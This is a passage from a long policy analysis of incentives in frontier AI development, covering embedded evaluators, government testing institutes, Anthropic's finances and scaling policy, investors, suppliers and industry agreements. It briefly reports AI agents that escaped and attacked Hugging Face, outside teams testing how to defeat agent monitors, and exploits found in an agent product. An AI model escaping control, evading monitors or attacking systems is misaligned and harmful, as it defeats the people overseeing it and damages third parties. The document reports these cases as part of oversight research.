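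OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will help correct unwanted behaviour in models as well as monitor their training, so it will partly be judging work it contributed to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

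The restrictions on interviews matter most. Embedding evaluators is useful partly because employees may tell them about problems that no document records, which is less likely if managers choose who speaks. METR had asked for private interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a White House agreement on independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

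### What METR had already learned

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became independent in 2023. For a time it had no formal right of access to any company, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It tested models when developers allowed it to, usually before a release.

In May 2026 METR published a pilot report on a different approach, covering February and March. The report assessed the risk that AI agents working inside a company might act against the company's intentions. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. METR concluded that, for this kind of risk, regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

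The attack on Hugging Face two months later supports that conclusion, because a review at release would have come too late. Secure AI Now's advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says METR had access to internal models and private information about how companies used them, and that no company could approve or reject the final report. METR also concluded that frequent outside assessment was among the most valuable steps available, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it does such assessments.

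METR's *Updates* describe two shorter visits, each lasting three weeks, in which researchers tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Outside reviews can be slow. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report came out in May, and its two reviews of the August report came out in October and November. In the pacing example, a delay of two or three months would be tolerable even at a hazard rate of 0.11. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk, not measuring the speed of its research. An embedded team could notice a change in speed sooner, but would have to publish quickly for rivals to benefit.

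Six people also can't read everything. By the staff estimate quoted earlier, Anthropic has more than 900 employees for each member of METR's team. Anthropic itself makes the comparison with resident bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

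### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially independent of it. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture doesn't meet the second condition. In September Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly because the work is urgent, though the company thinks governments or a shared pool should eventually fund it.

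Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years, according to the announcement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period, but the announcement gave no such fee. The magazine is right that Accenture has a conflict of interest, because it will be judging a company that pays it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, as Anthropic noted in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A finding that made customers nervous about AI could hurt Accenture's main business.

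More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wanted evaluators that are not owned by frontier companies, do no other significant business with them and are not paid according to their findings. OpenAI has accepted the condition about payment, although its assessors may still hope for another contract. Stan Ventures reports that in 2025 the company said it compensated outside assessors with money or cheap computing power but never according to their results.

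METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, according to its donation page. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose any one company's goodwill and still fund its work. Developers used to give it credits for computing power, however.

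Critics say METR's donors are too close to Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, but names no grant or sum. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR's rules would stop Karnofsky from directing a gift to it now, but they don't rule out money from a foundation he helped create. Staff also move between METR and Anthropic, as Joe Benton did.

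METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. This episode shows that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a major release.

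Developers still choose their evaluators, which gives them influence that no funding rule removes. METR can work without Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to enter. A company could replace a severe critic with a gentler one. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop a company from having no evaluators, but it would protect severe critics only if someone other than the company appointed them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has a related worry that a handful of organisations could end up controlling the oversight of AI.

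An evaluator that works inside several rivals is also a tempting target for spies. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs contracts or donations from the industry.

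Both have nevertheless relied on developers' consent. OpenAI and DeepMind promised the British government access to their models in 2023, and Altman announced early access for the American institute the following year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes among the outside testers of its models and said assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as release candidates. That is more access than a last-minute check would give, but less than METR's view of daily work at Anthropic.

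The institutes can still find serious faults. CAISI discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online, and an attack that used them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The company had good reason to cooperate, because the repair was quick and the faults could have harmed its customers. A finding that required a long delay would test a voluntary arrangement much more severely.

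Government testers have interests of their own. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, so it may find it awkward to recommend a delay that would help a Chinese competitor. Developers can also try to shape the institute that tests them. In 2024 OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill to give the American institute a larger role while arranging to work with it. Some people might see this as an attempt at undue influence, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*. The British institute has less reason to care which American company wins, but it depends on those companies for access to their models.

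## A single company and its investors, suppliers and customers

An evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides whether to hold it back. The cost to a developer of delaying a release became easier to estimate in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

### What a company gives up by slowing alone

A developer can slow down by keeping a finished model off the market, which loses sales immediately. It can also delay training its next model, which loses sales later, when rivals have something better to sell.

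Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least six months old. Its revenue probably wouldn't fall by 80%, since customers bought the newest Claude partly because it was available, but some customers would leave. Lasn argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that a customer can swap one model for another in an afternoon, and that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind.

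Anthropic's bills would stay much the same if its sales fell. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters finding that Anthropic would owe about 80% of an earlier, smaller total even if it didn't use the capacity. But customers mostly pay for what they use, so slow growth could leave Anthropic unable to meet its financing agreements, a risk that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes.

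Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it commits to growth before it knows what its next models will be able to do or how safe they will be.

These figures are a stronger argument against slowing for years than against pausing for a few months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the public share sale brought in another $79 billion. Together they would cover three years of payments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity in the third quarter. It bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing to serve its customers, and made an operating loss of $567 million. If it had trained less, it could have used some of its own chips to serve those customers.

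A company that slows down could also lose influence over the rules. Anthropic once commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The company's own history is some evidence against this, because it helped shape SB 53 in 2025, when OpenAI was still the more valuable company.

The benefits of slowing alone are harder to value, and most of them go to other people. A cautious company may face fewer lawsuits and keep staff who would otherwise resign over safety. But in Gan's example with three labs, the chance of catastrophe was still 57% when one lab held back. In *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic similarly argued that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI argued the same month that no single company should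 decide the pace of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can use some of this competition to improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, the process starts when a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and publishes its methods. The practice attracts staff, and sometimes customers and good press, so rivals copy it to avoid losing them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

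Amodei acknowledges that this strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the speed as well as the care, which is not worthwhile if even the best company's care is inadequate. thezvi adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent.

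Whether rivals copy a practice seems to depend on what it costs them:

| Anthropic's practice | Cost of copying it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| **Published safety policy (2023)** | Low, because each company sets its own thresholds | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months |
| **Embedded evaluators (2026)** | Moderate, because outsiders see problems and secrets | OpenAI promised the same, but on narrower terms |
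| **Strict filters on questions about biology** | High, because they block some legitimate research | Some advertised looser filters |
| **No sales to Chinese-controlled companies** | High, because it gives up revenue | None had followed, as far as Amodei knew |

In an announcement that MarketNews reposted, Anthropic says its own policy prompted the other two. The British government was also asking developers for such policies in 2023, so rivals might have written them anyway. Anthropic's influence is clearer in the case of the embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman made OpenAI's promise in response to Amodei's September essay.

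In a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei cited the two practices that did not spread as proof that Anthropic makes real sacrifices. They are good evidence of that, but they are also evidence against the race to the top, because a rival gained customers by not copying them. Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice than either practice, so rivals are unlikely to copy it merely to attract recruits.

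### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had to pause if a model reached a level before the protections were ready.

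The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same level without equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the danger and pressed for regulation. OpenAI added a similar exception to its policy in April 2025, which shows that companies can copy each other's exceptions as well as their precautions.

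Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Parallax's blog post *The Trust*, Anthropic would now stop only if it led the race and there was a material risk of catastrophe.

Making the promise depend on leadership has some logic, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model only a leader's pause lowers the frontier. But leadership is a matter of judgement, so if two nearly level companies both had this rule, each could decide that the other was ahead, and neither would stop.

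Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic added in its announcement that capability thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, and that one company could hardly meet the highest safety levels alone.

The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. Parallax reports more specifically that the strict rule put pressure on teams to play down what their models could do. Any promise to stop has this weakness if the people who measure a model work for the company that made the promise.

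Critics dispute how much Anthropic had promised. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that the text was clearly unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The old policy's exceptions weaken the claim that it was unconditional, but the commenter is right about the size of the change. The old policy made stopping the default, with exceptions, while the new one lets a company that is behind continue by default and stop only as an exception.

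Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. Tech Trenches, which makes this comparison, concedes that the dates don't show that money caused the reversal. But a pause would have put much more at risk by 2026.

The new policy replaced the fixed stopping rule with disclosure. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and, every three to six months, reports on risk, with some outside review. According to its record of changes, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, the power in April to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors in July.

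### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but for months offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei estimates that the delay used up a significant part of its lead of several months.

Investors kept backing Anthropic despite the delay. In late May, before the general release, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than double the February figure. Investors may have cared more about its fast-growing revenue than about the delay, or regarded the restricted model as proof of technical strength.

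A restricted release limits misuse by outsiders, but the developer can still use the model to build its successor. Elon Musk recommended much the same approach in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Restricting release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models in testing.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training GPT-6 Astra went further, but it seems to have done the company little harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) lists Astra's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

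Both companies delayed because of a specific danger they believed they could fix, and each decided for itself when to resume. A slowdown meant to let safety research catch up has no such clear end point, so it would be harder for one company to sustain.

### The promises of November 2026

Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. It describes Anthropic's own actions as first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, and the company hopes to formalise them over time. The embedded evaluators are the most developed of these steps. Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that Anthropic was also considering stronger human oversight of some research decisions.

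Voluntarily limiting the pace of its AI development would cost a company much more. thezvi interprets the October share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does. thezvi also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A few weeks later, Amodei was asking for a law to limit AI building better AI. The two positions are compatible, since a company can rely on a practice to compete and still prefer that nobody be allowed to use it. But they make it unlikely that Anthropic would accept such a limit alone.

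On 19 November, when the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the statement, in which he added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is about safety rather than speed, because it gives Anthropic no reason to wait if it is already confident. thezvi's complaint about the second essay also applies here. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but he doesn't say how it would find that out.

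### Who could make the company keep its word

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. State law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

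Public benefit corporation status gives directors a defence if they slow down and shareholders complain, but it doesn't oblige them to slow down. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can't enforce this duty. Directors of ordinary corporations also have some freedom to pause, because courts usually defer to their business judgement. A company can also give up public benefit status, as xAI did in 2024.

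Control of a company depends more on who holds the votes than on its legal form. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

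The founders could therefore slow Anthropic down even if every outside investor objected, and no outside investor could force them to do so. The Trust could appoint more cautious directors, but after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023, any board would hesitate to confront a chief executive whom the staff support.

### Investors and lenders

Investors can influence a company even without voting rights, because it needs their money. They could make funding depend on an outside safety review, or accept slower growth. Some investors have asked for information about AI risks. In December 2023, for example, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation.

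The terms of Anthropic's financing have rewarded growth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a deal under which Anthropic can pay some of its equipment leases with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes go to the chip company Broadcom and carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost almost $1.7 billion more a year. A slowdown that reduced revenue enough to miss the targets would trigger this penalty, whatever the reason for the slowdown.

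Shareholders can also gain from risks that are bad for everybody else, because they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion. Developing AI faster has a 95% chance of raising its value to $2.2 trillion and a 5% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts it and does $10 trillion of damage to others. Going faster would raise the expected value of the shares to $2.09 trillion (95% of $2.2 trillion). Shareholders would gain $90 billion on average, while the expected damage to others would be $500 billion.

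A large index fund has more reason for caution, because it also owns shares in many of the businesses that such an accident would harm. But the risk of extinction gives an investor little reason to choose one asset over another because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Before Anthropic's listing, Axios suggested that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to value it less. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. The shares still opened 34% above their offer price, so buyers either didn't mind the purpose or didn't expect it to cost them much.

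### Chip makers and cloud providers

Companies that sell computing power could set safety conditions in their contracts or refuse to supply a reckless developer. Many of them also have a direct stake in their customer's growth. Anthropic's four largest disclosed commitments go to these companies:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Broadcom** | About $161 billion | Shareholder, lender and partial guarantor |
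| **Google** | About $121 billion | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| **SpaceX** | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival and probably a major customer |
| **Amazon** | About $110 billion | Shareholder, reseller and rival |

Broadcom shows how a supplier can come to depend on a developer's speed. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. Broadcom would therefore risk its own money by pressing Anthropic to take a long and costly pause.

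Google and Amazon each hold a non-voting stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its investment in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Both companies also develop their own models. If Anthropic slowed down, they could win some of the customers it lost, but they would earn lower returns on their stakes.

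In a similar deal in November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, including the use of Nvidia's chips. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella as saying that the companies would increasingly be one another's customers.

If a single supplier refused to sell, the customer would often buy from a competitor. The chipmaker TSMC is the main exception, because most of the capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly in its factories. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned that plants elsewhere may not much reduce the dependence on Taiwan in the foreseeable future. TSMC could slow every developer that relies on these chips, but it would lose sales. It also has a stake in Anthropic, because it and five other technology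 companies together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the time of the listing.

Speaking out can also damage a developer's relationships with the suppliers it depends on. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China had caused problems with partners it relies on heavily.

Some contracts make it easier for a developer to slow down. InterCapital, an investment site, reports that the agreement with SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 let either side leave on 90 days' notice. A developer that wanted to be able to pause could ask for more terms like this, though it would probably pay more for computing.

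Lenders might slow the race without meaning to. Anthropic warned in November that some of its suppliers rely on borrowed money, and that its computing capacity could arrive late or not at all if that money became scarce. Such a slowdown would also affect safety researchers, who use the same computers.

### Insurers

An insurer has a reason to prevent accidents because it pays for them. It could require outside testing, charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. Similarly, American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the power plants they cover.

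Insurers' most visible response to AI has been to avoid the risk. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance may be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

An insurance exclusion leaves more of the loss with the developer, which should encourage care as long as the developer could afford to pay. It adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway. Insurance coverage also gives insurers little incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the premium reflects the chance of a large accident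 but not how bad it would be.

### Customers

A few large customers could have real influence over a developer. Two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Customers this large could ask for incident reports, independent tests or a promise to delay any model that fails those tests.

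Many business customers seem more concerned about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consulting firm Bain had cut costs by less than 10% through AI. In September Anthropic reduced the price of its Claude Opus models by 20%, after OpenAI had made much larger cuts. Lower prices leave a developer less money for precautions that customers don't notice.

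Some customers want fewer restrictions. Biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are. The US Defense Department refused to accept limits on how it used Claude, and Amodei says the dispute in February 2026 could have seriously damaged the company.

When customers can easily switch between AI developers, being first is worth less, which should make the race less intense. But each new model also gives customers a reason to switch again, so a developer that pauses risks losing them within months. Large customers could reduce that pressure by signing longer contracts that don't depend on having the newest model, but they would have to accept falling behind competitors that use a better one.

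## Agreements between competing companies

A developer that slows down loses fewer customers if its rivals slow down too, so companies that would never pause alone might agree to pause together. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined when a company has good reason to keep such an agreement. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

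### When a company gains by cooperating

In their account, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it doesn't. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else. Each company's choice depends on four payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

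The better choice also depends on p, the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is better if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

In the earlier example of two companies with nearly finished models, a was 50, b was 10, c was 70 and d was 30. Trust makes no difference in this case, because even a company certain that its rival will test gets 70 by releasing immediately and 50 by testing.

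Now suppose customers avoid a company that skips tests its rival has carried out, so that c, the company's payoff in that case, falls from 70 to 45. A company then gains 5 by testing if its rival tests, but loses 20 by testing if its rival doesn't. Testing is therefore the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival tests, is above 80%.

If p is 60%, testing is worth 34 on average and releasing at once is worth 39, so the company still releases. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation, and in this example a change in any one of them is enough to reverse the decision:

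| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Value of testing | Value of releasing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The rival seems more likely to cooperate | p rises from 60% to 90% | 46 | 43.5 |
| **Shared upside** | Cooperating together is worth more | a rises from 50 to 60 | 40 | 39 |
| **Low exposure** | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 10 to 25 | 40 | 39 |
| **Low advantage** | Defecting alone is worth less | c falls from 45 to 35 | 34 | 33 |
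| **Shared downside** | Defecting together is worth less | d falls from 30 to 15 | 34 | 33 |

Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b, while fines and lawsuits lower c and d. An evaluator who confirms that a rival is testing properly raises p. The factors also affect one another. For example, a company has more reason to trust a rival if it knows that the rival would pay a large fine for cheating.

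In line with the earlier models, Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies can retaliate against a rival that cheats, and harder when the leading companies are close together. They acknowledge that real companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A leading project that believed this would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify and what counts as close, so a rival can't safely rely on the promise.

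### Shared research and warnings

Competing companies can agree most easily on measures that don't require any of them to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members pay for outside research and compare their testing methods. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

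A company risks little by sharing a warning. The same trick often works against several companies' models, so each member benefits from hearing about it early. An accident at any member company could also turn the public against them all. Sharing warnings can build trust too, as participants in the 2017 workshops had hoped.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested models that were already on sale, so neither company risked delaying a new release.

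Rivals also cooperate to protect their business. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had joined forces against Chinese companies that copy their models. All three gain from this without slowing down, so it is weak evidence of whether they could agree on a slowdown.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original signatories included all the leading American developers and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

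By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it in August. Google published its framework on time, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a detailed account of the model's safety tests. This release led British parliamentarians to accuse Google of breaking a safety promise.

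Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but it is much harder to check whether it has kept its promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company can also weaken its own stopping rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and the Seoul commitments contain no penalties.

### Amodei's plan for a common pace

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that precautions were no longer enough and that companies should also limit their speed. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network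 of hijacked computers.

*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. Both points are fair, but they weaken the case for a particular date more than the case for slowing down, because Anthropic and Meta had similar, though less severe, incidents.

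Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

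- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer admits them, as Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination:** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Democratic coordination is the step that needs an agreement between competitors. Holland & Knight describes possible terms. Under a system of checkpoints, for example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer continued. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

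A limit on computing power is probably the easiest to check, because large training runs need huge data centres, but it would slow progress less as training methods improved. A limit on AI systems doing AI research would address Amodei's first concern more directly, but this research is part of a developer's everyday work, so an outsider would need extensive access to detect a breach.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's call, but they emphasised different remedies. Altman promised to admit evaluators and said OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules. The Indian Express reports that he also said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before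 release. Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release.

Under Altman's approach, each company acts alone, which avoids legal trouble but leaves each free to race. Musk's approach would show a company how careful its rivals are, but also how far ahead they are, which in a close race can make everyone less careful. A standards body could keep that information from competitors if it didn't depend on their staff to do the testing.

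### The White House accord

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement about safety checks. An executive order of the same day directed the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so the accord is not only about systems far beyond human ability.

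Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the people who signed for the six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although both develop their own models. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company promises |
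|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | To monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways |
| **Internal oversight team** | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults |
| **Outside auditor or evaluator** | To have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work |
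| **Independent board committee** | To have directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company deals with problems |

The promise about hacking closely matches the Hugging Face attack. The accord also requires monitoring to start during training, before a model's release, and most of the agents that escaped in July were running an unreleased OpenAI model. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its premise is that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still race.

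The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that falsely told investors or customers it was keeping the accord might be sued for deception, but one that openly left would face only embarrassment.

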